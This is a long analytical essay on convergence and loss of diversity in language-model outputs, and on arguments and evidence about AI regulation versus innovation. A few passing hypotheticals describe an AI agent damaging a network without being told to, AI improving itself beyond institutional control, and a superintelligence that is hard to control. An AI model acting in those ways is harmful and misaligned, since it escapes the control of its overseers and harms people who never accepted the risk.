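If models all tend to give the same answers, users can't get variety by switching models. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests, taken from real conversations with chatbots. A program converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then scored the similarity of each pair, with a maximum of 1. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, averaging 0.71 to 0.82. Two versions of Qwen, Alibaba's model, wrote identical mottos for a self-help page.

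Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object to comparing these numbers with the similarity of randomly paired answers, which is between 0.1 and 0.2, because those pairs mostly answer different questions. A fairer comparison is with two answers to the same request that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Such pairs typically have a similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of them score above 0.8. The pairs in Jiang and colleagues' data scored above 0.8 two to three times as often. Models therefore do converge, but much less than the comparison with random pairs suggests.

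The best-known example in *Artificial Hivemind* is a chart of metaphors for time, in which the answers form two groups, one about rivers and a smaller one about weavers. Schaeffer and colleagues gathered 750 new metaphors from 15 more recent models by Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. A river appeared in 80.5% of them, compared with 90.2% in the original data. The rest were spread across many rarer ideas, such as sculptors, pickpockets and glaciers, with no single runner-up. Both sides have evidence of heavy concentration, but they disagree about whether the alternatives have disappeared or become rare. The difference matters because rare answers are much easier to recover.

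Neither paper compares the models with people. Comparing time to a river goes back at least to Heraclitus, and people might choose that metaphor just as often. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers through crowdsourcing, but they suspected that most of the submissions came from language models and did not use them. Jiang and colleagues leave the cause open, mentioning alignment as one possibility along with shared training data and contamination by text that other models wrote.

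### Whether reinforcement learning finds anything new

In mathematics and programming, developers can reward a model for correct answers rather than answers people prefer. A program checks each answer, and reinforcement learning makes the correct ones more likely. This has greatly improved models' scores, but researchers disagree about whether it teaches models new solutions or only makes them more likely to produce solutions they could already reach.

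Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, started the dispute by giving models many tries at each problem. Trained models did better with one try, but base models solved more problems when given enough tries. An invented example shows how both can happen. A base model solves one problem in 50% of its tries and a harder one in 1%. After training, it solves the first in 95% of tries and never solves the second. Its average on a single try rises from 25.5% to 47.5%, but with 500 tries the base model would almost certainly solve both problems, and the trained model only one. In *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025), Karan and Du came close to the gains from reinforcement learning by changing how they drew answers from base models, without further training. This supports the idea that the base models already had the ability.

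Others have found exceptions. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues at Nvidia trained a small model for much longer and on more kinds of task, after which it solved some problems that the base model failed at however often it tried. *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025) used made-up operations on strings of letters. Reinforcement learning taught a model that already knew the individual operations to combine them, including in longer combinations than it had practised. The title of *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) directly contradicts Yue and colleagues. The subtitle of *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) is more modest, crediting the training with "a few decisions the base model would not make".

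Part of this disagreement is about words. A solution that a base model would find once in a billion tries will look impossible in any experiment that allows a thousand. If training raises the chance to one in a hundred, a researcher who wants the solution won't care whether the base model could already produce it. The unreleased OpenAI model behind the 722 manuscripts had presumably received a lot of this training, and its work still surprised mathematicians.

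The narrowing matters more for later training. According to *PRISM* (2026), a model that keeps sampling variants of one solution gets feedback only on that solution, so its training stalls. Training too hard for correct answers may therefore reduce how much the model learns later.

### A theorem on hallucination and breadth

These results concern particular models, and better methods might overturn them. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) asks whether some conflict between being right and being varied is unavoidable.

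In their setting, a "language" is a set of strings of text, and the true language K contains every valid string. The learner knows a list of candidate languages L₁, L₂, L₃ and so on, possibly without end, and knows that K is one of them, but not which. It receives a sample S of n strings drawn at random from K and produces a generator Gₙ. Write supp(Gₙ) for the set of all strings that this generator could ever output, and K \ S for the valid strings that were not in the sample. Kalavasis and colleagues define two goals:

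- Consistency: the probability that supp(Gₙ) ⊆ K \ S approaches 1 as n grows. The generator eventually produces only valid new strings, so it does not hallucinate.
- Breadth: the probability that supp(Gₙ) ⊇ K \ S approaches 1 as n grows. The generator can eventually produce every valid new string. Kalavasis and colleagues call failure to do so mode collapse.

The theorem applies to any list of languages that is not "identifiable in the limit", meaning that no learner can be sure of eventually settling on the right language, however many valid strings it sees. For such a list, no algorithm can achieve both goals if its generators write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, as today's language models do. An algorithm can always achieve consistency alone.

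For example, suppose one candidate language contains all the positive whole numbers, and each of the others contains all of them except one. The learner has seen a million numbers, but not 4,000,017. That number may be the forbidden one, or it may not have come up yet. If the learner includes every unseen number, it may include the forbidden one, but if it leaves some out, it may exclude valid ones. More examples don't settle the matter, because there are always unseen numbers. A cautious learner could output only numbers larger than the size of its sample. Once the sample size reaches the forbidden number, the learner will never make a mistake again, but at every stage it will exclude some valid small numbers.

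The loss in this example is small, and the theorem does not establish how large it has to be. Kalavasis and colleagues note that Kleinberg and Wei later designed an algorithm that eventually stops hallucinating and still covers a substantial part of the language. The theorem also does not account for probabilities. A model that mentions the candle once in a million answers has full breadth by this definition, even though users would almost never see that answer. The theorem also assumes that every string is either valid or invalid, which suits arithmetic better than poetry.

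The most important exception is when the learner also sees invalid strings marked as invalid. An algorithm can then achieve both consistency and breadth for any list of languages. Kalavasis and colleagues conclude that human feedback after the initial training could both reduce hallucination and limit mode collapse. The theorem requires feedback that separates right from wrong. Feedback that rejected false answers and treated all true ones alike would not have penalised the candle. Preference training also ranks good answers against one another, which may explain why feedback often caused the collapse in the experiments.

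### Getting variety back

The easiest way to vary a model's answers is to raise the temperature, a setting that controls how often the model picks less likely words. Temperature T changes a word's probability p to a value proportional to p^(1/T), so a higher temperature makes the probabilities more even. Many users treat it as a control for creativity.

Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues tested that belief in *Is Temperature the Creativity Parameter of Large Language Models?* (2024) by having one model write stories at different temperatures. Higher temperatures made the stories only slightly more novel but noticeably less coherent. One would expect this, because temperature affects the choice of each word rather than the choice of ideas. Suppose a higher temperature raises the chance of a nonsensical word from 0.1% to 1%. A 100-word answer will then contain at least one such word 63%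 of the time, up from about 10%, but its main idea may still be a familiar one, such as comparing time to a river.

Later tests gave similar results. Jiang and colleagues doubled the temperature to 2.0 and used a method called min-p to exclude the least likely words. Even so, 61% of the pairs of answers had a similarity above 0.8. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that this shows only that min-p is weak, because the human ratings its inventors collected do not show that it increases diversity.

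Changing the request works better. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, one measure of the spread of each model's answers rose by 66%. Among the answers they could classify, the share that used the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%. However, the number of distinct ideas did not rise by a statistically significant amount, and far more answers were impossible to classify. Schaeffer and colleagues did not test whether the new metaphors were good.

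Verbalized sampling, which Zhang, Yu and colleagues proposed in 2025, means asking the model for several answers at once, each with its probability, such as five jokes about coffee instead of one. The user or a program then picks from the list. They reported 1.6 to 2.1 times as much diversity in creative writing as with an ordinary request. Much of the benefit may come simply from asking for a list. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) used simple questions to compare the method with a plain request for all possible answers. When GPT-4o could give up to 100 answers, the plain request covered 92.8% of the possibilities and a version of verbalized sampling covered 87.2%. With a small Llama model, verbalized sampling was slightly ahead.

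Both approaches depend on the user or the product's maker asking in the right way, but developers can also change the training. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes DivPO, which keeps good but rare answers in the training data, and CRPO, which rewards novelty and surprise as well as usefulness. *PRISM* adds a control that steers the model towards different correct solutions, and reports that this prevents collapse during reinforcement learning on mathematics and code. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) trains a model to give a different kind of answer for each of several special markers in the request. These results come from the methods' inventors and need independent tests. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* cites work finding that current methods cannot preserve diversity only where it helps, for example in metaphors for time but not in the date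 of the Battle of Hastings.

### The older dispute about image classifiers

Researchers had a similar argument about image classifiers. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2019), Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues constructed a data set in which accuracy on ordinary inputs conflicts with accuracy under attack. One feature of each input matches the correct category 95% of the time, and an attacker can't easily change it. Many other features are each weakly correlated with the category, and an attacker can reverse those correlations with tiny changes. A classifier that combines the weak features can be almost perfect on ordinary inputs. But they proved a limit which implies that any classifier with 99% accuracy on ordinary inputs would be right on at most 19% of inputs under attack. A classifier that used only the first feature would be right 95% of the time, with or without an attack.

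Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues measured standard image collections in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) and found that images from different categories were further apart than twice the largest change attackers are usually allowed to make. A classifier that is both accurate and robust must therefore exist for those images, so the proof of a conflict, though correct, doesn't apply to them. The trade-off that engineers observe comes from their training methods.

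Kirk and colleagues suspect that there is some limit on how far diversity and generalisation can rise together in language models, but that current methods haven't reached it. The success of simple changes to the prompt supports their view, because a model that can produce more variety when prompted differently has not lost all of it.

### The case for putting predictability first

In *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Zhou, Moreno-Casares and colleagues argue that developers should put people's ability to anticipate whether an AI system will give correct and safe results ahead of the system's performance. Without that predictability, they say, people cannot properly trust a system, control it or decide who is liable when it fails.

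The argument is strongest where mistakes are hard to notice. Suppose one system gets 95% of 1,000 tasks right, but its 50 errors could be anywhere. Another gets only 90% right, but all its errors are in one recognisable kind of task, such as reading handwriting. The second system is more useful, even though it makes twice as many errors, because its users can give those 100 tasks to a person and rely on the rest. Users of the first have to check all 1,000 tasks or accept 50 hidden errors.

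Predictability in Zhou and colleagues' sense needn't make a model less creative, because it means being able to predict whether a result will be valid, not what the result will be. A lack of variety doesn't make a model predictable in this sense either. If a system always gives the same wrong answer to a question, its users may still have no idea that the answer is wrong.

The demand for predictability is harder to meet in frontier research. People predict a system's success mainly from its record on similar tasks, and a real discovery may not resemble anything in that record. If society allowed AI only where it could forecast the results, it would give up some of the most valuable uses. A reliable checker can replace the forecast where one exists. Where none does, Zhou and colleagues' case for predictability is the stronger one.

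### A less varied model is not necessarily a safer one

Under the reward formula, training can make a model safer without making its good answers less varied. Suppose that 1% of a model's answers to some request are harmful, and that the reward model scores those answers 0.3 below all the others, which tie. With β at 0.05, training cuts the share of harmful answers to about 0.0025%, roughly a 400-fold reduction, and the others keep their relative proportions. In the earlier example, by contrast, training cut the candle's share from 10% to 3% without preventing any harm. If developers report only that a model has become more consistent, readers can't tell which of these happened.

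Losing variety can help with safety in some situations. West and Potts suggest that their aligned models' poor results in games may be desirable, since players use unpredictable strategies in competitive and possibly deceptive settings. But the same results show that an opponent who knows a model's habits can exploit them. An agent negotiating for a customer or a program guarding a network would be worse at its job if the other side could guess its next move.

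A further risk is that similar models may miss the same errors. Suppose two models each miss 5% of the faults in a piece of software. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss only 0.25% of the faults, so the second model is a useful check on the first. If they always make the same mistakes, both will miss the same 5%, and the second model adds nothing. Jiang and colleagues warn that combining several models may not give true diversity if their training overlaps.

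Safety testing depends on variety, because a tester that always tries the same attack will miss the others. Kirk and colleagues therefore suggest that for red-teaming, as for story-writing, developers may do better with a model that has not been through RLHF.

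## The argument that tolerating surprises protects the freedom to innovate

The political argument for tolerating surprises is about people more than machines, and about what they lose when somebody else decides in advance what they may try. Its best-known sources mostly concern markets, nuclear power and the internet. As premises and a conclusion, it runs roughly like this:

1. Nobody knows beforehand which uses of a new technology will prove valuable.
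2. A rule that allows only the uses people already know to be good will therefore block some valuable ones, and nobody can list what it has cost.
3. People discover most dangers by trying things. Preventing every danger in advance fails where prediction is poor, and it uses up resources that people need for recovery.
4. Most errors are small enough for society to survive and learn from.
5. So the law should let people try new technology unless someone shows that it will do serious harm, and governments should concentrate on coping with mistakes.

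The claim that most errors are small often goes unstated, but the conclusion doesn't follow without it.

### Hayek and the uses nobody foresees

In FEE's *The Case for Freedom* (1960), the economist Friedrich Hayek bases his defence of liberty on human ignorance. He argues that there would be little case for liberty if anyone could know everything that affects our present and future wishes. Since we rarely even know who knows best, he would let many people try different things in competition and see what emerges.

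Hayek therefore argues that the importance of a freedom does not depend on how many people use it, and that a freedom used by one person in a million may matter more to society than any that everybody uses. Suppose a million people each find a different use for a new tool. One use is worth $100 million, and the others are worth $10 each. A regulator who blocked only the most valuable use would leave 99.9999% of the uses alone but destroy about 91% of the value, and nobody would complain because nobody would know what they had missed.

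This explains why the innovation lost to a restriction is hard to see, but it doesn't show how much is lost. Without evidence, the same reasoning would count equally against every restriction, including a ban on selling uranium. Finding out how much innovation safety rules have prevented requires measurement.

Hayek also thought that people overrate freedom of thought compared with freedom of action. He argued that new ideas come largely from people doing practical things in new circumstances, so they would stop coming if only thinkers were free. This is a problem for proposals to let an AI system's outputs vary widely but keep its conduct within a set task. Yet Hayek, who did not value unpredictability for its own sake, wanted institutions to improve people's chances of correct foresight wherever possible, so that they could make better use of their freedom.

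### Wildavsky on trial and error

Aaron Wildavsky (1979) applied similar reasoning to danger in *Trial Without Error*, which he wrote to the journal *American Scientist* days after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. He used the phrase "trial without error" for the demand that nobody try anything without a guarantee against mistakes. He argued that people can't do anything new if they have to know how it will turn out, and that the steam engine would never have passed such a test.

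His objection to anticipation is partly about cost. Possible harms vastly outnumber those that have happened, so proving a technology harmless means ruling out one possibility after another. Small organisations can't afford this, so innovation slows and the risk ends up concentrated in a few large ones. If something unexpected then goes wrong, these organisations are likely to all respond too late and in the same wrong way, after spending on prevention what they needed for recovery.

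Suppose a town has $10 million and can imagine 20 disasters, each of which would cost $1 million to prevent, so it can prevent only ten. If its experts can tell which ten are the most likely, preventing those may be worth the money. If they are only guessing, the next disaster has an even chance of being one of the other ten, and the town will have nothing left for ambulances or repairs. The case against anticipation therefore depends on how well experts can predict disasters and on what prevention costs. Vaccinating children against measles, for example, is a form of anticipation that leaves hospitals with more resources.

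Wildavsky still wanted some prevention. He wrote that leaving everything to resilience would overload people's capacity to respond, and he would have guarded against the most likely or most dangerous evils. In *Searching for Safety* (1988), he agrees that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm. In *The Prophylactic Presidency*, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) say that if the slightest error could spread and cause a catastrophe, we would need to anticipate "difficulties from which we could not recover".

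*Searching for Safety* also argues that taking risks makes societies richer, and that richer societies are safer. In a 1988 review, Martin Katzman accepted this as a broad historical claim but doubted that further wealth always helps. Utah was poorer than Nevada, yet its people lived much longer, which he attributed largely to lifestyle. An AI product that makes a rich country slightly richer will not necessarily make it safer.

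### Permissionless innovation and large errors

The policy analyst Adam Thierer turned these ideas into a rule for legislators. In *Permissionless Innovation*, Thierer (2016) says that governments should generally let people experiment with new technologies and business models, and deal with any problems later. Anyone who wants to restrict an invention beforehand should have to make a compelling case that it will do serious harm. He objects to how American regulators treated 23andMe, which sold a $99 home genetic test. In 2013 they ordered the company to stop marketing health information with the test, and later allowed it to give customers only limited results.

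Thierer relies heavily on history. People feared the telegraph, the portable camera, caller identification and Gmail, but soon got used to them and developed manners to deal with the nuisances. These are good examples of people adapting, but the fears were mostly about privacy, etiquette and the quality of news. Someone who disliked being photographed could object, and object again the next day if that didn't work. We can learn little from these examples about a technology whose first serious failure kills thousands of people.

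He makes an exception for harm that is tangible, immediate, irreversible and catastrophic, and notes that governments restrict uranium and bazookas. However, his table of cases where precaution might make sense also lists "highly probable" as a condition. If a harm had to meet every condition, tail risks would never qualify, because they are improbable by definition. Uranium might not qualify either, since any particular buyer is unlikely to build a bomb. The exception is more sensible if a very large harm can make up for a low probability, but then it covers many more of the fears about AI.

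The size of errors matters just as much to Hayek's argument. In an endnote highlighted in Econlib's *More Highlights* (2017), he quotes the physicist J. A. Wheeler: "Our whole problem is to make the mistakes as fast as possible." This is excellent advice for a theorist, whose mistakes do little harm. But suppose that one of the million uses in the earlier example does $1 billion of damage. Society ends up about $890 million worse off, even counting the use worth $100 million. The rare use that does most of the damage may be as hard to predict as the one that brings most of the benefit. Hayek partly accepted this, admitting that freedom carries a risk of serious failure even for the majority and promising only a high probability of a net gain.

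### Narayanan and Kapoor's case for resilience

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, have developed the argument most fully for AI. In *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, they compare AI to electricity and the internet. They expect it to change the economy over decades, because firms have to build products and reorganise their work before they benefit. They also think people can keep control of it without drastic measures.

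This slow spread does not protect against misuse, because an attacker can use a new model without reorganising a company. Narayanan and Kapoor rely instead on resilience, which they want governments to strengthen in advance. Some of the measures would help whatever AI turns out to be, such as protecting the free press, hiring technical experts into government, setting up early-warning systems and requiring firms to report incidents. Others, including open model releases and competition among regulators, would help if AI is a normal technology but could make a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people) harder to control. Narayanan and Kapoor admit this and recommend pursuing these measures cautiously and being ready to change course. But nobody can recall an open-weight model, so a change of course would affect only later releases.

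"AI as Normal Technology" rejects estimates of the probability of a catastrophe as a basis for AI policy. It appeals to the liberal democratic principle that the state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. The paper does not oppose all regulation, and it calls the supposed trade-off between regulation and innovation false. For example, American legislation in 2000 made electronic signatures legally valid, which helped people trust online commerce, and clear rules for small drones in 2016 led to many more registered drones and pilots.

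In May 2026 the Knight First Amendment Institute published a further essay by Narayanan and Kapoor on what they call extraordinary government interventions. These have three marks:

- They are precautionary, restricting people because of harm that officials expect, not harm that has happened.
- They restrict people who are not directly responsible for the harm, such as a firm whose product a criminal might misuse.
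- They bypass the normal process of government, for example through emergency declarations or executive orders.

An intervention can be extraordinary without having all three marks, but the more it has, the stronger the justification it needs. Narayanan and Kapoor regard voluntary testing before release as relatively mild and chip export controls as modest. They worry more about licensing that lets officials decide which models anyone may release.

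The marks are a useful test, but some of the measures that Narayanan and Kapoor favour would have them too. They want better screening of synthetic biology orders, so that terrorists can't buy what they need for a weapon. A compulsory screening rule would apply before an attack and burden suppliers who had done nothing wrong. It may well be justified because the burden is small and the danger large, but people argue for restricting AI models on the same grounds. Responsibility is also different when nobody has misused the system. If an AI agent damages a network without being told to, the firm that built or ran it can't blame a criminal for misusing it.

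### Single points of failure

In AI, nonproliferation means limiting how many people and organisations hold powerful systems. Nuclear nonproliferation was costly but partly enforceable, because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI has no such physical bottleneck. They estimate that publicly available models are at most a few months behind the best ones, and the main techniques are widely known. To keep capable models out of reach, governments would therefore have to keep adding restrictions, perhaps on open-weight models and even on the movement of researchers.

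They also think the policy is brittle. If safety depends on a few firms keeping their models secret, a single theft or a cheaper way of training defeats it, and society may have prepared no other defence. Concentration also means that an attacker who finds a flaw in one model can exploit every application that uses it, much as computer worms exploited the spread of Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. It also leaves fewer researchers able to study the models closely.

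But limiting the number of holders makes a theft less likely. Suppose each organisation with a dangerous model has a 2% chance each year of having it stolen, and that the thefts are independent. With ten holders, the chance of at least one theft in a year is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. With two it is about 4%. Restriction is then worse overall only if it makes a theft more than about 4.6 times as damaging, for instance because nobody has prepared for one. Narayanan and Kapoor give good reasons to expect more damage, but they don't show that it would be this much greater. Governments could also restrict models and build defences, so that the restriction is no longer a single point of failure. Narayanan and Kapoor accept part of this when they say that testing before release could give defenders more time.

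### The encryption precedent

In the 1990s the American government restricted exports of encryption software, which scrambles messages so that outsiders can't read them, because it feared criminals would use it. It also proposed building in a back door for officials, and it opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released encryption software. Court rulings and executive action eventually rolled back the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. Narayanan and Kapoor see this as a warning about what a government can destroy when it restricts a general tool because some people will misuse it.

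The comparison with encryption is limited because encryption is mainly a means of protection, and officials feared that criminals would use it to hide crimes, not to commit them. Fuzzers, which Narayanan and Kapoor also discuss, are a closer comparison. These programs find flaws in other software by feeding it large numbers of strange inputs. Attackers and defenders could both get them for free, but defenders gained more, partly because they had better access to the systems they were testing. Even so, Narayanan and Kapoor concede that early computer worms completely upset the balance between attackers and defenders for a time, that 15-year-olds brought down major websites, and that government action might have reduced the harm. They also mention that terrorist attacks with dynamite helped lead to an expansion of government surveillance, which society accepted.

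### Why governments neglect resilience

Despite the arguments for resilience, governments spend little on it. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute this to the number of institutions that have to act. Legislators must provide money, agencies must cooperate, and thousands of schools, hospitals and power companies must improve their own defences. American government is bad at this because it has accumulated so many procedures and points at which someone can block a decision. Restricting a few AI firms is quicker, since a president can do it by order, and burdening the companies that create the risk is morally satisfying. Narayanan and Kapoor find no concrete federal action even on measures that both sides support, such as transparency and auditing.

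This is a convincing diagnosis, but it weakens their case for relying on resilience. A government that can't organise the defences may end up with neither defences nor restrictions. They predict that policymakers who fail to invest will later have to take extraordinary measures that are more onerous and less effective. They also count it as an advantage that resilience doesn't impose costs on AI companies, but if the companies don't pay to protect a hospital against AI-assisted attacks, the hospital or the taxpayer will have to.

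### Thompson's reasons for calling AI abnormal

The journalist Derek Thompson prompted the 2026 essay with *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), which praises *AI as Normal Technology* and agrees that ordinary growth and low unemployment fit its predictions. But Thompson asks what happens if AI begins to improve itself, with each model building a better one. Cars changed the world, he writes, but "they did not transform themselves into fighter jets and coronaviruses". If AI did improve itself, its abilities could grow faster than laws and institutions can adapt, and the first country to reach that point might gain a lasting advantage.

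According to Narayanan and Kapoor, Thompson also points to risks in computer security and biology, and to emergent abilities that a model's developers didn't expect. He thinks these could force governments to stop firms from selling products that are too dangerous. They reply that he never defines the restrictions he means, and that demands for more government power will keep growing if nobody says where they should stop. Their challenge is fair, but it deals mainly with misuse by people and hardly touches self-improvement, which their 2025 essay sets aside by rejecting the idea of a sudden takeoff in AI's abilities.

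Thompson and Wildavsky both start from the fact that nobody can predict what a new technology will do. Wildavsky concludes that people will try to prevent the wrong dangers, while Thompson concludes that waiting for the danger to appear is reckless. Which of them is right depends on the largest error that AI could plausibly cause and how quickly it would spread.

*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) objects to the choice of comparison. It grants that AI may spread slowly, but argues that a gradual change can still be unlike any earlier one. Many past predictions of a complete break were wrong, but if that proved the next one wrong too, no change could ever be bigger than those before it. The paper still holds that Narayanan and Kapoor's policy conclusions may be correct, because slowing down defenders would be especially dangerous if AI is abnormal and adversaries are improving their attacks.

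### Freedom for people, firms or machines

The argument from ignorance best supports freedom for people. Hayek wanted to protect the person who might do something useful, and since nobody can identify that person beforehand, everyone must have the freedom. For AI, this favours letting users, researchers and small developers adapt models to purposes their makers never considered. It also counts against restrictions that makers impose, such as limits on how other developers may retrain a model, which Narayanan and Kapoor include among the measures that centralise control.

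The case for freedom for firms is less direct. Thierer denies that permissionless innovation is about protecting corporate profits, but the argument gives reasons to let firms experiment, since people often need a company to turn an idea into a product. This case for firms depends on competition. Rothenberg (1993), in *Social Strategy and Tactics in the Search for Safety*, summarises Wildavsky's view as a preference for a competitive market, which is good at trial and error, over preventive regulation. Hayek opposed monopolies that stop others from trying to do better, and Wildavsky wrote that he would want to limit nuclear power if it looked likely to dominate the energy industry. If a few companies came to control the best models, their freedom could reduce everybody else's, and Hayek's reasoning would support intervention against them.

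Ortega's *Beyond Alignment* goes further and defends unpredictable AI in much the same terms as unpredictable people. Hayek's older argument for human freedom doesn't justify this. He expected useful accidents because millions of people have different knowledge, habits and aims, whereas a million copies of one model have learned much the same things. An unreliable machine can also make its owner less free. For example, a drill that slips makes it harder for a carpenter to try a new joint. Narayanan and Kapoor defend wide access to AI but want people to stay in control of it, and they object to letting models make safety decisions that users could make for themselves.

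If machines were conscious, there would be a moral reason to give them freedom, whether or not they discovered anything. *Is AI as Normal Technology a Misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, supports legal rights for machine minds that its author would regard as conscious persons.

### People who did not choose the risk

Someone who installs an experimental AI assistant on a laptop has accepted some risk, but a patient whose operation is cancelled because a criminal used AI to attack the hospital has not. Wildavsky knew that risk has to fall on somebody, and wrote that the relevant question is who will bear which kind. He also proposed a "rule of sacrifice", which AEI's *Searching for (AI) Safety* (2024) explains as the idea that a system stays stable as a whole only if its parts face risks and learn to adapt. He denied that particular people must give up their lives or limbs for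 the group. The post concludes that open-source AI should be central to any safety strategy, but it doesn't say how to keep failures from harming people who never agreed to take the risk.

Defenders of innovation can answer that restrictions also harm people without their consent. Wildavsky argued that avoiding the risks of nuclear power would make energy more expensive, which hurts the poor most. A patient who dies waiting for a drug that AI would have helped to find did not choose the delay. This argument is a good answer to the claim that prohibition is free of risk, but it doesn't show that restrictions harm as many people as innovation does, or that society owes both groups the same thing.

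The liberal principle that Narayanan and Kapoor use against restrictions can also be used against permissive policies. If reasonable people can reject the belief that AI may become uncontrollable, they can also reject the belief that it is a normal technology whose failures society will absorb. A government that acts on the second belief exposes people to a danger on grounds they don't accept. The principle would favour permission only if restricting people needed more justification than exposing them to risk, and those in danger have good reason to dispute that.

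Compensation could make the arrangement fairer. Katzman observed that people are least willing to accept technologies that benefit many but concentrate the harm on a few victims. He was therefore surprised that Wildavsky was so critical of tort law, which lets injured people sue for damages and spreads the loss. The remedy works best for moderate losses with a clear cause. Victims of an AI failure could collect damages only if they survived, could show who was responsible, and the firm had enough money to pay them.

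## What safety rules did to innovation in other industries

Nobody can list the inventions that a rule has prevented, but economists can sometimes estimate how many there were. They usually compare products that a rule affects with similar ones that it doesn't, before and after the rule changes. Suppose patents for pacemakers fall from 100 to 80 a year after a new rule, while patents for X-ray machines, which the rule doesn't cover, rise from 100 to 110. The estimated effect is −20 − 10 = −30 patents a year. This estimate is right only if pacemaker patents would also have risen by 10 without the rule.

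Most of this research counts patents or new products, but a patent doesn't show that anyone uses the invention. The studies also rarely put a value on the injuries or intrusions that a rule prevents, so they can measure how much the rule reduced innovation but not whether its benefits outweighed that loss.

### Phone apps and the EU's data protection law

One of the largest estimates of lost innovation concerns the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect on 25 May 2018 and restricts what firms may do with personal data. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019. The number available fell by about a third during 2018, from a peak of 2.8 million, and the number of new apps per quarter fell by 47%.

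Whether this matters depends on which apps disappeared. Developers launch an app if they expect its revenue to exceed the cost of making it. The law raised costs and cut advertising revenue, so developers dropped their least promising ideas. If they could predict success perfectly, users would lose only apps that hardly anyone wanted, but if they couldn't predict it at all, 47% fewer apps would mean 47% fewer hits. The number of apps that reached 10,000 or 100,000 installations soon after launch fell nearly as much as the total, which supports Hayek's view that nobody knows beforehand which uses will prove valuable. Janßen and colleagues use a model of demand to estimate that the law will eventually cut consumer surplus (what apps are worth to users beyond what they pay) by 32%.

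Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) replied that the paper had largely measured a clean-up by Google. In December 2017 Google announced that apps would have to meet newer technical standards, and it then removed outdated ones for the first time in the store's ten years. On a single day in March 2018, almost two months before the law took effect, 116,654 apps disappeared from the store. Apple had always removed old apps from its store, and the total there hardly changed that spring.

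Google's clean-up of its app store is a strong objection to the figure for apps that left, but a weaker one to the figure for new apps. Janßen and colleagues found that launches also halved in Apple's store, where the clean-up can't have been the cause. Their survey of 650 German developers also suggests that the GDPR had an effect. One in seven had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements, and one in eleven had finished an app and decided not to launch it. But launches began to fall in 2017, before the law applied. Developers may have been anticipating it, or the market may have been filling up. The law covers any firm that handles Europeans' data, wherever it is based, so there was no unaffected group to use as a comparison.

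### French firms with 49 employees

A French labour law offers a cleaner comparison. Once a firm has 50 employees, it must set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3% of its payroll, form a health and safety committee and meet other obligations. *The impact of regulation on innovation* (Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, 2023) studied 182,347 firms between 1994 and 2007. Larger firms were generally more likely to hold patents, but the share with patents dipped among firms just below the threshold. Firms with 45 to 49 employees also responded less than others when foreign demand for their products rose, apparently because they preferred not to grow.

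Aghion and colleagues estimate that the rules act like a 2.6% tax on profit and reduce economy-wide innovation by 5.7%, which would lower annual growth from 1.7% to 1.6%. The loss was confined to incremental patents. Suppose a firm just below the threshold earns €1 million a year. A small improvement would add €20,000 but push the firm over the threshold, where a 2.6% tax would take about €26,500, so the firm is better off without it. An invention that added €200,000 would still leave the firm almost €169,000 better off after the tax.

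The dip near the threshold is good evidence that the rules discourage some firms. The 5.7% figure is less certain because it depends on a model of how firms grow, and the main sample left out firms that started with more than 100 employees. An earlier comparison between countries, by Griffith and Macartney, found the opposite pattern, with employment protection reducing radical but not incremental innovation. The rules in this study also aren't product safety rules. The study is most useful for showing how a sharp threshold changes behaviour.

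### DuPont and medical implants

Liability can discourage innovation even among firms that nobody has sued. In 1990 Vitek, the leading maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt after its products failed. Patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied the plastic and had far more money. Silicone suppliers faced similar lawsuits over breast implants. Implants were a tiny market for these large companies but carried an enormous legal risk, so many stopped selling to implant makers of any kind.

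*When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices between 1985 and 1995. It excluded jaw and breast implants, whose makers had other reasons to cut back. Patenting of the remaining implants, such as heart valves, fell by 36% relative to other devices. American firms cut back more than foreign firms, which could more easily buy from foreign suppliers. This makes lost patient confidence in implants a less likely explanation for the decline. DuPont's own patenting of plastics did not decline.

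Firms may have moved their researchers from implants to other devices, which would exaggerate the gap, although Galasso and Luo found little sign of this. They put the cost of the missing devices at $4.1 billion a year or more, but did not subtract the cost of any injuries those devices might have caused.

In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers from liability if they took no part in designing or making the implants, while the makers remained liable. Implant patenting recovered four to five years later, though Galasso and Luo offer this as an illustration, not a measurement of the law's effect. If the law caused the recovery, limiting who was liable was enough to restore innovation.

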